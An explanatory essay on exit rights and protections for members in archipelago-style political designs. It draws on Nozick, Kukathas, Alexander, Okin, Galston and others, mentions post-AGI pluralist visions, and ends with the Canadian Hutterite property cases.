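# Exit rights and protections for members of self-governing communities in a divided future

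## What is a divided future, and why does it depend on the right to leave?

A divided future is a world in which many communities hold their own territory, live by their own rules and let people move between them. Philosophers, political theorists and bloggers have been proposing such worlds since the 1970s. They argue that people have long disagreed about how to live, and that a single set of laws leaves some of them under rules they detest. Dividing the territory would let a strict religious town, a commune and a free-market city exist side by side, without any of them having to win an election against the others to survive.

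The proposals use different names for much the same parts. An enclave is a community that governs its own territory by its own rules within a larger order. An archipelago design is any plan for a world of many enclaves that people may move between. In most of these plans, an overarching authority stands above the enclaves and enforces the few rules that bind them all. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted two ways people respond when an organisation disappoints them. Exit is leaving, and voice is staying and trying to change the organisation from within.

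The right to leave matters more in an archipelago design than in an ordinary liberal state. A liberal state limits what a majority may do to an individual. Its courts will strike down a town's ban on a religion, for example. An archipelago design deliberately gives up most of those limits so that communities can enforce strict rules. The designers expect the strictness to stay tolerable because people who hate it can leave. This affects internal minorities most, meaning groups inside a community that are weaker than its majority or leaders. They cannot outvote the majority and may have no outside court to appeal to, so leaving may be their only protection.

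### Nozick, Kukathas and Moldbug

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known academic form. Most of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) defends a minimal state, which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does little else. In the preface, Nozick grants that such a state may seem "pale and unexciting", but argues that its structure is exactly what can be saved from the utopian tradition.

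Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like, and it comes into existence with you and its other inhabitants in it. Every rational inhabitant may then stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants may do the same. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an "association". He calls a world that forbids some of its inhabitants to emigrate an "east-berlin", after the half of the city that was then behind the Berlin Wall.

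Nozick argues that a stable association contains no subgroup whose members would each do better on their own, because such a subgroup would secede. Suppose you have made yourself absolute monarch and live off everybody else. The others would be better off in the same world without you, so they imagine that world and move there, and you are left with nobody to rule. (A closely related idea in game theory is the core, the set of divisions of goods that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone.) Many associations also bid for each person, much as firms bid for a worker, until the person receives roughly what his or her presence is worth to the others. Nozick offers this as an intuitive argument, not a proof. People in the model have no constitution or court to protect them from exploitation, but they can escape it by leaving.

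Nozick lists several ways the real world differs from his model. We cannot create the neighbours we would like. Communities get in one another's way and need some means of settling disputes. Finding out about other communities takes resources, and so does moving. Some communities may also try to keep members ignorant of the alternatives so that they will not leave. Nozick calls the model's real-world counterpart the framework. It is a wide range of communities that people can enter if admitted, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. Each community makes its own rules, while the minimal state is the overarching authority and protects the rights that no community may violate. He writes that "utopia is meta-utopia", meaning a setting for experiments in living. In *The framework for utopia*, a chapter on this part of the book, Bader reads him as trying to show that the minimal state is inspiring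 as well as legitimate.

The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it need not be. They may restrict books or sexual conduct, and a commune may insist that every member share equally. Nozick would forbid a national government to do any of this, but he permits communities to do it because people contract into them. The right to leave lets people settle in whichever community comes closest to their own values. Nozick also thinks nobody could design the best society for creatures as complicated as people, so he prefers a "filter", in which people try out many arrangements and leave the poor ones.

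In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) argues that we should picture a free society as many competing and overlapping jurisdictions, including the state, rather than as a hierarchy under a superior authority. Religious groups, cultural minorities and other associations make rules for their own members, and the state keeps the peace among them without trying to make them liberal. Freedom of association includes the freedom to leave, so no authority has a permanent hold on anyone who rejects it. The most contested part of the theory is that it requires little beyond this freedom to leave.

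Patchwork, from 2008, has very different politics. Its author, the software engineer Curtis Yarvin, wrote as Mencius Moldbug, and his admirers credit him with founding neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy. On his blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, he proposed a world of "sovereign joint-stock republics", small territories that companies own and govern. The blogger Scott Alexander later summarised the early proposals in *Moldbug Sold Out*. By his account, each city-state's ruler owes nothing to voters, a board of directors can remove the ruler at any time, and few barriers stop people or capital from moving elsewhere. Modern international law does not bind the city-states, and no authority stands above them. Residents, like customers, have exit but no voice, and Moldbug expects the threat of losing them to make a ruler govern well.

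### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander had a design of his own, and it is the most detailed of the four on what happens to a person who wants to go. Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, starts from a difficulty in liberalism. If the state may act only against violence and theft, it can do nothing about a cigarette billboard, even though the billboard leads more people to smoke. If the state may also act against indirect harms, every faction can describe whatever it dislikes as an indirect harm and try to ban it, and the old fights over religion and morals start again. His way out is to let each community pick its own answer. He tells it as a story in which a wizard reveals a chain of islands that geographers had missed, hands out free ships, and adds rules as problems come up:

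1. Any group large enough to sustain itself may found a colony. Most colonies write a charter that states their ideals and their form of government, which can be anything from an absolute monarchy to a direct democracy, and they ask only people who agree with those ideals to enter.
2. No community may make war on another. All of them belong to a united government, UniGov, and contribute to a common military that stops invasions.
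3. UniGov controls spillovers, the harms that one community's activities do to others. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens the rest, UniGov tells them to stop, and the military backs the order.
4. Each community decides how much contact it has with outside information. If it bans a certain kind of film, no other community may broadcast such films into it, and nobody may import televisions into a community that wants to live without modern technology.
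5. Anyone may leave at any time. UniGov keeps embassies close at hand, and a person who walks into one and asks to go receives a free ticket out. If a community uses the slightest coercion to keep someone, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field".
6. Communities may turn immigrants away, but the capital may not. UniGov runs it as an inoffensive, neutral place for people who want nowhere in particular, and it takes anyone who comes. People who like none of the existing communities can also gather supporters and ask for a ship to found a new one.
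7. Some people would raise children in a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then move somewhere cheaper once the children had grown up. To discourage this, UniGov charges such leavers extra tax. Alexander first imagines the money going to the old community, then notices that a woman who had fled persecution would be paying her persecutors, and suggests that UniGov keep it.

In the story, people are proud of UniGov because its protection lets them stay different from their neighbours. It does very little else. Alexander compares it to the night-watchman state of libertarian theory, apart from its rules about children and taxes.

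For Alexander, the first purpose of leaving is escape. He concedes that nobody should have to abandon home because of oppression, but where nobody has managed to end it, he considers a way out a large gain, and he compares it to making sure a battered wife has a shelter to go to. The second purpose is leverage. Factory owners whose workers can all leave for the communally owned factory down the road will have to offer them something better, perhaps a union. Alexander offers Archipelago as a pure case against which to compare existing societies, not as a practical plan, and notes that the real world has no empty frontier.

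### Divided futures in writing on advanced AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the idea in discussing the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. One of their fears is that whoever controls such systems, or the systems themselves, could permanently impose a single way of life on everybody.

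*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts hopeful accounts of the world after AGI into five rough clusters. In one, abundance makes cooperation more rewarding than conflict. In others, humanity postpones permanent choices until it knows more, bargains with its AI successors for a share of the universe, or has AI systems work out what people would want on reflection. The fifth, "liberal pluralist futures", is close to the archipelago idea. Nobody may impose a utopia on anyone else, not even a superintelligent AI that is confident it has found the correct values. Exit rights enforce this rule: "If you can leave, no one can trap you in their utopia." The task is then to build structures in which different sets of values can coexist, without first settling which are right.

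The survey, whose author favours this cluster, also lists its assumptions. Leaving must remain meaningful even when some parties are vastly more capable than others, people who agree on little else must agree on the framework, and there must be enough room for those who leave to have somewhere to go. The survey describes the question of who would enforce the right to leave as a major unsolved problem.

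Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, calls Nozick's meta-utopia arguably the closest thing to a consensus view of a good society after AGI. The consensus he means is that of a few overlapping circles, among them AI alignment researchers and effective altruists, and the judgement rests on his own reading of their work. It is evidence that the idea is current in those circles, and tells us nothing about the wider public. He then sorts possible futures by whether communities manage to keep their cultures going and by how easily people and ideas cross the borders between them:

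| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures last** | Enclosure: closed communities that nobody can get out of | Meta-utopia: distinct communities with movement among them |
| **Cultures dissolve** | Collapse: no culture holds together and no new one can start | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

Ramsahoye thinks freedom of movement is perhaps the most important measure of a meta-utopia. He wants legal protection for leaving and entering communities, and some way for dissatisfied groups to found new ones. He thinks the nearest thing today is the charter city, a new city with its own laws inside an existing country. By this measure, he considers the present world closer to enclosure than to meta-utopia, because borders restrict movement and existing states own nearly all the land. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of the essay, adds that a community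 that closes its borders to avoid being swamped by a stronger culture also traps its own members.

### Children, dissenters and captive members

Alexander gives an example of someone who would be harmed if she could not leave. Some conservative Christians, tired of a godless world, found a community where they pray together and are very happy. One couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, living under a charter that only her parents chose. Alexander argues that the least UniGov can do for her is guarantee the embassy, where she can ask for a ticket the moment she decides to leave and be on a flight to a lesbian separatist community the next day.

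The same daughter could belong to each of three groups at different times. At eight she is a child, and may not know that she can leave. Alexander adds that her upbringing may have convinced her that she is evil, or that leaving would betray her family, so he requires every child to attend a class taught by a UniGov representative. At twenty she may be a dissenter, a member who rejects some of the enclave's rules or beliefs. She may love her parents and the place, and want to stay and see the rules change. In that case she lacks voice, and the embassy is of little use to her.

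Or she may want to leave but find that her father has locked away her papers, that she owes the community money, or that somebody has threatened her sister. She is then a captive member, meaning someone who wants to leave but whom others hold back by force, threats, debt, withheld papers or dependence. Alexander relies on UniGov's soldiers to rescue her, which assumes an authority able and willing to march on a town for one resident.

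## Is a bare right to leave enough?

Alexander would provide an embassy and a free ticket for anyone who wants to leave. Kukathas asks only that every community allow formal exit, meaning that nobody uses force or the law to keep a member in. In his view, a community that allows this may otherwise treat its members as it sees fit. Other philosophers have argued with him about this since the 1990s, mostly over the position of women in conservative religious and ethnic groups.

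Suppose Hanna is 19 and grew up in an enclave where girls leave school at 11. She reads slowly and has never had money of her own. Her parents have arranged for her to marry a man she has met twice, and she dreads the marriage. The enclave has no law against leaving, and nobody has threatened her. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, outsiders may do for her.

### Kukathas's argument

Kukathas published an early version of the argument in 1992 and the full theory in *The Liberal Archipelago*. It runs in five steps:

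1. People disagree deeply about how to live, and conscience is their most important motive. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of the book, gives the reason: acting against conscience causes anguish, and some people would rather die than do it. Nobody should therefore have to live in a way that he or she cannot in good conscience accept.
2. People can live by their conscience without having chosen their beliefs. Kukathas describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, in Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his own area and has no real means of evaluating his faith. He has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. It may even be in his interest to keep challenges to that religion away.
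3. People follow their conscience together with others who share it, so they need freedom of association. This freedom covers groups that reject liberty and equality, because an outsider who made such a group liberal would be forcing its members to live against their conscience.
4. Freedom to associate includes freedom to leave. Kukathas calls this the individual's "only fundamental right", in a passage that Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, quotes, and he holds that people have it whether or not their community recognises it.
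5. As long as a community forces nobody to stay, outsiders must tolerate what it does inside its borders.

The claim about the fisherman divides Kukathas from many other liberals. His main opponent, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, values toleration because it helps people to lead autonomous lives, meaning lives they can examine and revise. Kymlicka would therefore not tolerate a group that denied girls an education. Kukathas puts toleration first and gives autonomy no special place, since some communities do not value it. Much of the disagreement about Hanna comes from this difference in priorities. Fagan also points out in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that most theorists ask what political authority should do, while Kukathas asks who should have it.

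Kukathas describes a case similar to Hanna's. Fatima lives in a village where her role is to be a wife and mother. She has accepted this and does not want to live anywhere else, and nobody would stop her from leaving. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, report that Kukathas counts her as free even if she does not know that leaving is possible. In his view, she need not have chosen her life, as long as she has not rejected it and nobody would hold her there if she did. By this standard Hanna is free too, although she dreads what is coming.

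In a passage from 2002 that Baccarini and Perhat quote, Kukathas accepts that his liberal order could contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and "the physical oppression of women". It would leave many vulnerable people, especially children, "at the mercy of their groups". A community would also have no duty to develop its members' ability to make choices, so it could give them very little schooling. He finds these results bad, but he is unwilling to let a state decide what is morally right for people with different standards.

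Outsiders are therefore allowed to do little for Hanna. They may not stop the wedding or make the enclave teach her, but they may tell her that she can come to them and take her in if she does. In an essay on libertarianism, Kukathas (2001) discusses communities that hold people against their will or in ignorance of anywhere better. He mentions informing and educating those people as one way libertarians could try to build a libertarian order there, but he does not plainly recommend it.

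### Those least able to leave

The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the members who suffer most in a group are often the least able to leave it. She was thinking mainly of women and girls.

Imagine that Hanna has a brother. He stayed at school until he was sixteen, learned carpentry, and sells furniture outside the enclave to customers who would help him find a room. He and Hanna have the same formal right to leave. He could use it next week but has little to escape, while Hanna has good reason to go and almost no means. The enclave's rules about girls produced this difference, so its leaders can hardly cite the equal right as proof that they treat the two equally.

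Okin also objected that a woman should not have to choose between her community and fair treatment. Even if Hanna were fully able to leave, she would have to give up her parents, her sisters and perhaps a religion she still believes in to escape the marriage. Her brother keeps all of these without having to choose.

Fagan supports the point about ability with Sawitri Saharso's study of married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. Dutch law gives these women the same right to divorce as anyone else. But Saharso says that they are brought up to obey a husband unconditionally, that their standing as adult women depends on being married, and that their religion forbids divorce and remarriage. Parents who take a daughter back face disgrace. Some of the women stay with husbands who abuse them. To show how deep the attachment can be, Fagan quotes a Hindu woman's account of a wife's role, which begins,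 "My culture is like blood coursing through every vein in my body." The study covers only leaving a marriage in one community, and Fagan doesn't say how many women are unable to leave. He also grants that some of them reflect on their lives and change them. Still, Saharso describes people in a rich liberal state who had a full legal right to leave but could not use it in practice.

Baccarini and Perhat make a similar point by replacing Fatima, who is content, with Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but does not know that she could live any other way. If she found out, she would probably not survive the journey alone, and if she did, she would lack the skills to live decently outside. Kukathas's general reply to such cases is that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's pay makes it more costly to quit, and nobody thinks that is wrong. The comparison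 does not hold for Hanna, because a pay rise makes staying better, while ending a girl's schooling at eleven makes leaving worse. Baccarini and Perhat likewise object that the community's own deliberate practices have made every prospect outside miserable.

According to Cannold's *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, Okin thinks a liberal state should tolerate a group's discrimination against women only where the women are truly free to leave and build a life elsewhere. By that test the state should not tolerate Hanna's enclave as it stands, since it sent her out of school with nothing to live on. In *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple*, a Chilean law thesis on Kukathas's theory, Martínez Vera (2013) adds that Okin would let the state punish people who force women to marry.

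The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh considers demands of this kind excessive. In *A Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin's earlier work, he takes her to mean that minority communities should generally have no group rights until they have reformed their own practices. He calls that impractical, dangerous and counterproductive, partly because nobody can measure inequality between the sexes beyond a certain point. Outsiders also misread what they see. Parekh writes that some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear a headscarf partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. French feminists took it for simple submission. His warning applies to anyone who would judge Hanna's whole community by its marriages, since another girl there may want the match her parents have made. It has much less force against a rule that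 girls must stay at school as long as boys, because an inspector can check that without interpreting anybody's motives.

### Injustice that a person can avoid

The legal philosopher Leslie Green raises a different objection in *Rights of Exit* (1998). He notes that churches, universities, clubs and families all regulate what their members believe and do in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did the same. Members who complain are often told to love it or leave it. Green argues that the chance to leave does not make an unjust practice just.

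This differs from Okin's point about ability because it would apply even if Hanna had everything she now lacks, including a finished education, savings, and a friend in the next town with a spare room. If her community wrongs her by treating her as something for her father to give away, it would still wrong her then. She could avoid the wrong, but she would have to bear the burden of leaving home. People readily accept this reasoning about states, agreeing that a government that jails its critics cannot defend itself by pointing out that emigration is legal.

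Kukathas argued in an exchange with Kymlicka that people may freely take on large risks. Green accepts this but thinks the real question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that group members need no rights besides exit. For many groups in an ordinary city, the difference is considerable. A man who stops going to church usually keeps his flat, his job and his vote. But an enclave governs territory, so Hanna cannot leave the community without also leaving the town, her work and everyone she knows. The difference in risk that might excuse a club from respecting its members' rights largely disappears in an archipelago design, so Green's argument is stronger there than in the cases he wrote about.

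Kukathas could ask who gets to say that the marriage is unjust. He holds that when a majority and a dissenter disagree about what is fundamentally right, nobody can settle the terms by appealing to fundamental rights, and the two sides should separate. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Baccarini and Perhat cite, has a partial answer. People in every age have used much the same means to hurt others, including physical pain, confinement, hunger, rape and mutilation. Nearly everyone considers these bad, including the people who inflict them. Barry's list would cover a family that beat Hanna for refusing the wedding, but not clearly one that sulked and stopped speaking to her.

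If Green is right, outsiders may protect Hanna from serious injustice whether or not she could have left. How much they may do depends on what counts as serious injustice, and her arranged marriage is a hard case as long as she can refuse it. Kukathas set a similar limit in his early work, where he wrote that communities would be bound by a ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". Green observes that nothing in the rest of Kukathas's argument seems to support this ban. Kukathas can either keep it, which gives members a second fundamental right besides exit, or drop it and be left with the physical oppression that he conceded in 2002.

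### Does staying show consent?

Many defenders of exit rights rely on an inference that Kukathas does not need. Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, describes it as part of the view that then dominated the philosophical literature. The inference is that if nothing objectively prevents a woman from leaving, and she stays despite treatment that looks harsh to others, the state should conclude that she values membership more, all things considered, than an end to the treatment. The idea is at least as old as Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that by staying in the city he has agreed to obey them.

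Weinstock disputes that staying implies consent. Hanna can have her community with the marriage, or she can have neither. If she stays, she shows at most that she prefers the first option to the second, just as a man who hands his wallet to a robber prefers that to the alternative. She may most want to keep her community and refuse the husband, but nobody is offering her that. Her staying therefore doesn't show whether she accepts the marriage.

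Even the comparison between packages may be worthless as evidence if she had no real alternative. Fagan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that consent cannot make an arrangement legitimate when it merely reflects a lack of capacity or opportunity to do anything else. O'Neill adds that institutions can cause that lack by limiting a person's ability to act independently and by giving her many duties to others. If Hanna is still in the enclave at 25 with two small children, an official who concludes that she must be content is wrongly treating her staying, which is an effect of the marriage, as approval of it.

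Kukathas can reply that he never claimed that Fatima had consented. She "may not choose at all and still remain free", he writes. But he defends toleration because it lets people live by their own conscience, so he does need some reason to think that the members are living by theirs. Baccarini and Perhat press him on this with the example of a judge, Meghan, who convicts a man after an intelligence agency has hidden the relevant evidence from her. She follows her best judgement, and yet the verdict reflects the conscience of the people who deceived her. A community that keeps its girls ignorant of every other way of living may be in the agency's position. (Whether people can be free when their upbringing has shaped what they want is a larger problem.)

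On this argument, officials cannot close Hanna's file just because she has stayed. They would have to find out what she wants, ideally by asking her in private. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, an article on women in minority communities, objects to the exit view for a similar reason. A state that treats itself as a bystander can blame these women's situation entirely on their communities, when it is partly responsible itself. Neither argument settles what officials should do once they have asked. If Hanna said she wanted the marriage after all, Baccarini and Perhat would accept her answer, provided she had been able to choose otherwise.

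### Kukathas's answer

In *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas agrees with Okin that the interests of women and the toleration of cultures conflict, which some of her critics had denied, but argues that multiculturalism should take precedence. His fuller reply to her, *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012), opens with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman, wrote in 1899, when she was about Hanna's age. Kartini says that she could break with her country's old traditions if her love for her parents, a stronger bond, did not hold her.

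In Martínez Vera's summary of the chapter, Kukathas calls his position the principle of simple exit. He describes it as a principle of non-recognition because it means refusing to recognise any power of a group to keep a person in it. A weak member of a group can submit, try to persuade the others, or leave. Kukathas considers the first two inadequate and rests his case on the third. He thinks the state should intervene only as a last resort, since it may make things worse, and that reform has to come from inside the group, through the people its rules hurt. Some object that the most oppressed are the least able to leave. He replies that the worse a person's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave, and that the ability comes from the incentive.

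Only the last of these replies answers Okin directly, and it is weak. Hanna will leave if she expects life outside to be enough better than life at home to justify the difficulty of getting there. Kukathas is right that harsh treatment makes staying worse and so gives her more reason to go. But the rules that make her life hard at home also make leaving less attractive. Because she left school at eleven, she can expect only poorly paid work outside, and having no money makes the journey harder. Harsher treatment may therefore make both options worse, so it won't necessarily make leaving more attractive relative to staying. Even if she strongly wants to leave, she still needs money for the bus.

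Kartini's life supports Kukathas's general claim only in part. Macmillan's *Kartini* relates that she attended a Dutch school until her family took her out at twelve, and that she then did not leave her home for four years. She knew that European women lived differently and strongly wished to escape, but she did not. According to The Jakarta Post's *Kartini between Islam, nation building and feminism* (2016), she had to marry the regent of Rembang in 1903, as his fourth wife. Kukathas can fairly say that no government could have dissolved her love for her parents, and that a shelter or a ticket would not have tempted her. But this is also a reason not to rely on exit. A right to refuse the marriage without losing her family would have helped her, and this is very close to what Okin wanted for women in her position.

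His warning about the state is more persuasive. If the police arrest Hanna's father, the household may lose its income and her relatives may blame her. Norton, who sympathises with much of the theory, takes the record of failed interventions as a reason for caution, not as proof that intervention is never justified. He would have the state make sure that everyone gets an education and has some other means of support, and that children get medical care their parents refuse. These measures are less likely to break up a family than a prosecution is.

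Martínez Vera also reports that Kukathas concedes that people who leave must have somewhere to go, and that the wider society must leave room for them to live as they wish. Effective exit means being able to leave in fact, which takes knowledge and means as well as a destination. Once Kukathas grants that a right to leave is empty without a destination, he needs a reason not to require knowledge and means too, because the right is just as empty for Hanna if she lacks the fare or can't read a timetable.

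### Is formal exit necessary, sufficient or neither?

A formal right to leave is not enough. Okin argues this on the grounds of ability and Green on the grounds of justice, and a community could address one concern without the other. An enclave that educated Hanna well and paid for her ticket would have made her able to leave, but it could still treat her unjustly while she stayed.

Kukathas's argument also has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. He allows a majority to withhold schooling partly because the majority has a conscience too, and may believe that it must preserve the group. Baccarini and Perhat ask why the same conscience would not permit the majority to forcibly stop members from leaving. Kukathas forbids that, so he must think that a member's freedom to leave outranks the majority's wish to keep her. It is hard to see why that freedom should rule out force but not an upbringing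 designed to have the same effect.

Fagan finds that Parekh, Kymlicka and Kukathas all consider a formal right to leave necessary, although only Kukathas considers it sufficient. Suppose that Hanna's enclave gave girls excellent schools and let them choose their husbands, but posted guards at the border to keep members in. If she lost her faith, good treatment would not make up for having to spend her life under rules she could not in conscience accept. The right is morally necessary, even though a few people manage to leave without it, as some did from East Berlin. A community that forbids its members to leave cannot claim that they live under its rules by choice, and in an archipelago design that claim is what justifies letting it be strict.

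Kukathas could still say that anyone who demands more than formal exit must also give somebody the power to provide it. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has proposed an archipelago with much stronger conditions, in which even a theocracy would have to educate its young people so that they could make informed choices among societies and leave without harm to their well-being. Baccarini and Perhat prefer this to Kukathas's version but think it unstable. Otsuka admits that members with such an education may leave the community or change it so much that its old form is lost, which gives its leaders a strong reason to stop teaching them. A central state would then have to step in, as it would have had to for Hanna when she was eleven, and Baccarini and Perhat doubt that the result would differ much from an ordinary liberal state.

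## What makes a person able to leave?

The American political philosopher William Galston would let communities live by rules that most liberals dislike, provided that their members can leave. So far he agrees with Kukathas. But Galston thinks the right to leave has to be one that people can use, and in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he set four conditions for that:

1. Knowledge: the person is aware of ways of living other than her own.
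2. Capacity: she can assess those alternatives if she comes to want to.
3. Psychological conditions: nobody has brainwashed her, or put her under some other non-physical pressure so heavy that a state could justifiably step in.
4. Fitness: she could take part effectively in at least one other way of life.

Hanna, the 19-year-old who left school at eleven and dreads her arranged marriage, meets some of these conditions better than others. She knows about the town outside because her brother sells furniture there. She could probably compare life there with life at home if somebody described the town honestly. She does badly on fitness, since she reads slowly and has no trade. An engineer in another enclave might have the opposite problem. He could find work anywhere, but his teachers have told him since childhood that outsiders kill people like him. More schooling would help Hanna but not the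 engineer, so it helps to check each condition separately.

### How much ability is enough?

Baccarini and Perhat arrive at a similar list by asking what people need to live by their own conscience. They add that a member needs accurate information about her own situation and about other places. A mother may know of several towns that would take her and still stay because her husband has told her, falsely, that she would legally lose her children if she left.

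They also require that at least one alternative offer a reasonably good life, which they take to include physical safety, conditions for good health, the company of other people and some activity that uses a person's talents. If Hanna's only alternative were to sleep in a bus station, it would not meet this standard.

Cultures disagree about what a good life is, so a critic may ask who is to set this standard. Baccarini and Perhat borrow another reply from Brian Barry. Some people complained that the defeat of smallpox in India had left the goddess Sittala Devi, who protected people from the disease, without a purpose. They called it a Western prejudice to assume that health is always better than sickness. Barry answered that believers had valued the goddess because they thought she kept smallpox away, so they too preferred to be healthy. This reply works for disease, hunger and violence,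 but an official can't use it to judge whether a quiet flat and a warehouse job are a decent exchange for a house full of relatives. An overarching authority would do better to guarantee a low minimum and let each member judge the rest of the comparison.

Nobody has to use these abilities, so a contented member like Kukathas's Fatima could stay. Baccarini and Perhat object only when a community withholds the abilities. They compare the freedom its members then have with the freedom Jean-Paul Sartre attributed to a prisoner, who can still choose how to react to imprisonment. The comparison goes a little too far, because Hanna, unlike a prisoner, is not locked in. But they are right that a political right normally has institutions behind it, since the right to vote, for example, would be worth little without polling stations.

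Galston's conditions do not separately mention money, papers or a place that will take the person in. With those added, officials could work from a list like this one:

| What the person needs | How an official could check | What an overarching authority could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask her to name two places where she could live and explain how to get there | A class for every child and regular visits to adults |
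| Capacity | Test her reading and arithmetic, and ask her to compare two offers | Schooling up to a set level |
| Psychological freedom | Talk to her alone, more than once | A stay outside before she decides |
| Fitness | Find out whether she speaks the language used outside and can do paid work there | Language lessons, training and certificates that other enclaves accept |
| Means | See whether she holds her own papers and can pay for the journey and the first months | Replacement papers, a ticket and a leaving payment |
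| Destination | Confirm that a particular place has agreed to take her | A city open to everyone |

Officials can check all of these conditions except psychological freedom with some confidence. In a private conversation, they may learn that someone is frightened, but they are much less likely to learn that her upbringing has taught her to want no other life.

### Which exit costs can an authority reduce?

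Even a person who meets every condition on the list will lose something by leaving. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry sorted these losses into three kinds according to what a liberal state may do about them.

Intrinsic costs are part of what it means to be outside the group. An excommunicated Catholic can no longer receive the sacraments, and no government can restore them to her. Associative costs arise when other people use freedoms they are entitled to use, as when old friends stop calling or a sister leaves a former member out of a family wedding. A state could prevent this only by forcing people to keep up friendships, so Barry thinks a liberal state should tolerate it. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose, as when an ordinary employer dismisses a worker because his church has expelled him. The state may forbid such acts or make up the loss.

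Suppose Hanna leaves. She loses the blessing her religion gives to obedient daughters, which is an intrinsic cost. Her mother stops speaking to her, which is an associative cost. The workshop where she sewed keeps her last three months' wages, which is an external cost, and an overarching authority should get the money back for her.

If Hanna's mother is silent only because she is ashamed and angry, outsiders can only make sure that letters and visits remain possible in case she changes her mind. But if the elders have told her that she will lose her house if she speaks to her daughter, her choice is not really free, and the authority can act against the penalty without telling her how to treat Hanna. It could protect any member who wants to stay in touch with someone who has left. For many people that would matter more than money, since family is often what they are most afraid of losing.

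Property is harder to place in Barry's scheme because the scheme depends on knowing who has a right to what. If an enclave owns every house and field, it can say it has taken nothing from members who leave, because they owned none of the property.

### Hofer v. Hofer

The Hutterites are a Christian group who farm in colonies and own everything in common, following the example of the first Christians in the Book of Acts. When some members of a Manitoba colony joined the Radio Church of God, an American church that broadcast its preaching, the colony expelled them. They sued for a share of its assets, but in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's highest court upheld the expulsion and refused them a share.

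Justice Roland Ritchie, writing for the majority, treated the colony as an arm of the Hutterite church, not a partnership from which each member could withdraw a share. The members had agreed that the property would stay with the colony if they left the church, and he did not think that holding them to this agreement violated their freedom of religion. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion and that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away in practice. He thought it was almost impossible for a Hutterite to give up his religion when doing so meant losing everything he had worked for. Pigeon also regarded the farm as a business, even though the farmers ran it out of religious conviction.

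In *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, the legal scholar Alvin Esau contrasts Hutterites with members of ordinary congregations, who keep their own homes even if they lose a dispute over the church building. A Hutterite usually lives and works in the colony from birth to death and, unless the colony makes him a gift, leaves with "nothing except the skills he or she might or might not have acquired".

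Later rulings followed *Hofer v. Hofer*. In a 1975 income tax case, a federal judge, Thurlow, applied it and held that the farming profits belonged to the colony's trustees. The members were entitled only to their subsistence, so its value was their whole taxable income. This kept their tax bill lower, but it also meant that a member could work for forty years without building up any claim he could take with him if he left.

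The next dispute began when Daniel Hofer Sr. of the Lakeside colony made a pig feeder that he said he had invented. Another colony had patented a similar one, and Lakeside told him to stop. He refused, and he also would not accept the traditional punishment of eating and worshipping alone. By Hutterite tradition, a member who will not accept punishment has removed himself from the church, so the colony considered Hofer and the sons who supported him to have left. The Supreme Court of Canada (1992) ruled that the expulsions were invalid because the colony had not given the men proper notice of what it was going to decide or a chance to answer. According to Esau, the colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion and awarded the men, who had lived in the colony all their lives, no share of its assets.

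A fair hearing protects people from a hasty or dishonest expulsion, but those who are expelled are just as poor afterwards. A Hutterite can't safely prepare by saving up, either. The Supreme Court of Canada thought that, even while the men were still members, the Lakeside colony might be able to reclaim the property they had been accumulating.

Ritchie's argument from agreement is strongest for an adult who sold a farm and joined knowing the terms. It is much weaker for someone who grew up in the colony and had never owned anything. Pigeon was right about the effect on belief, but a full share is not the only remedy. A man who wants to change his religion needs enough to live on while he starts again, and that amount has little to do with the value of a hundredth of the colony's land. Ritchie's reasoning rules out treating him as a part-owner, but it does not rule out paying him something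 on other grounds. A payment based on what people need when they leave would address most of Pigeon's concern without turning the colony into a partnership.

Hutterites have sometimes divided their property. In the 1990s a dispute over a senior elder split the roughly one hundred colonies in Manitoba almost evenly, and both sides claimed to be the true church. Esau reports that their leaders eventually ended the lawsuits by agreeing to divide the assets of the contested colonies in proportion to each side's numbers. So a communal group can survive a division. But the shares went to large factions that went on living communally and could keep a lawsuit going for years, which gave them bargaining power that a single person who leaves does not have.

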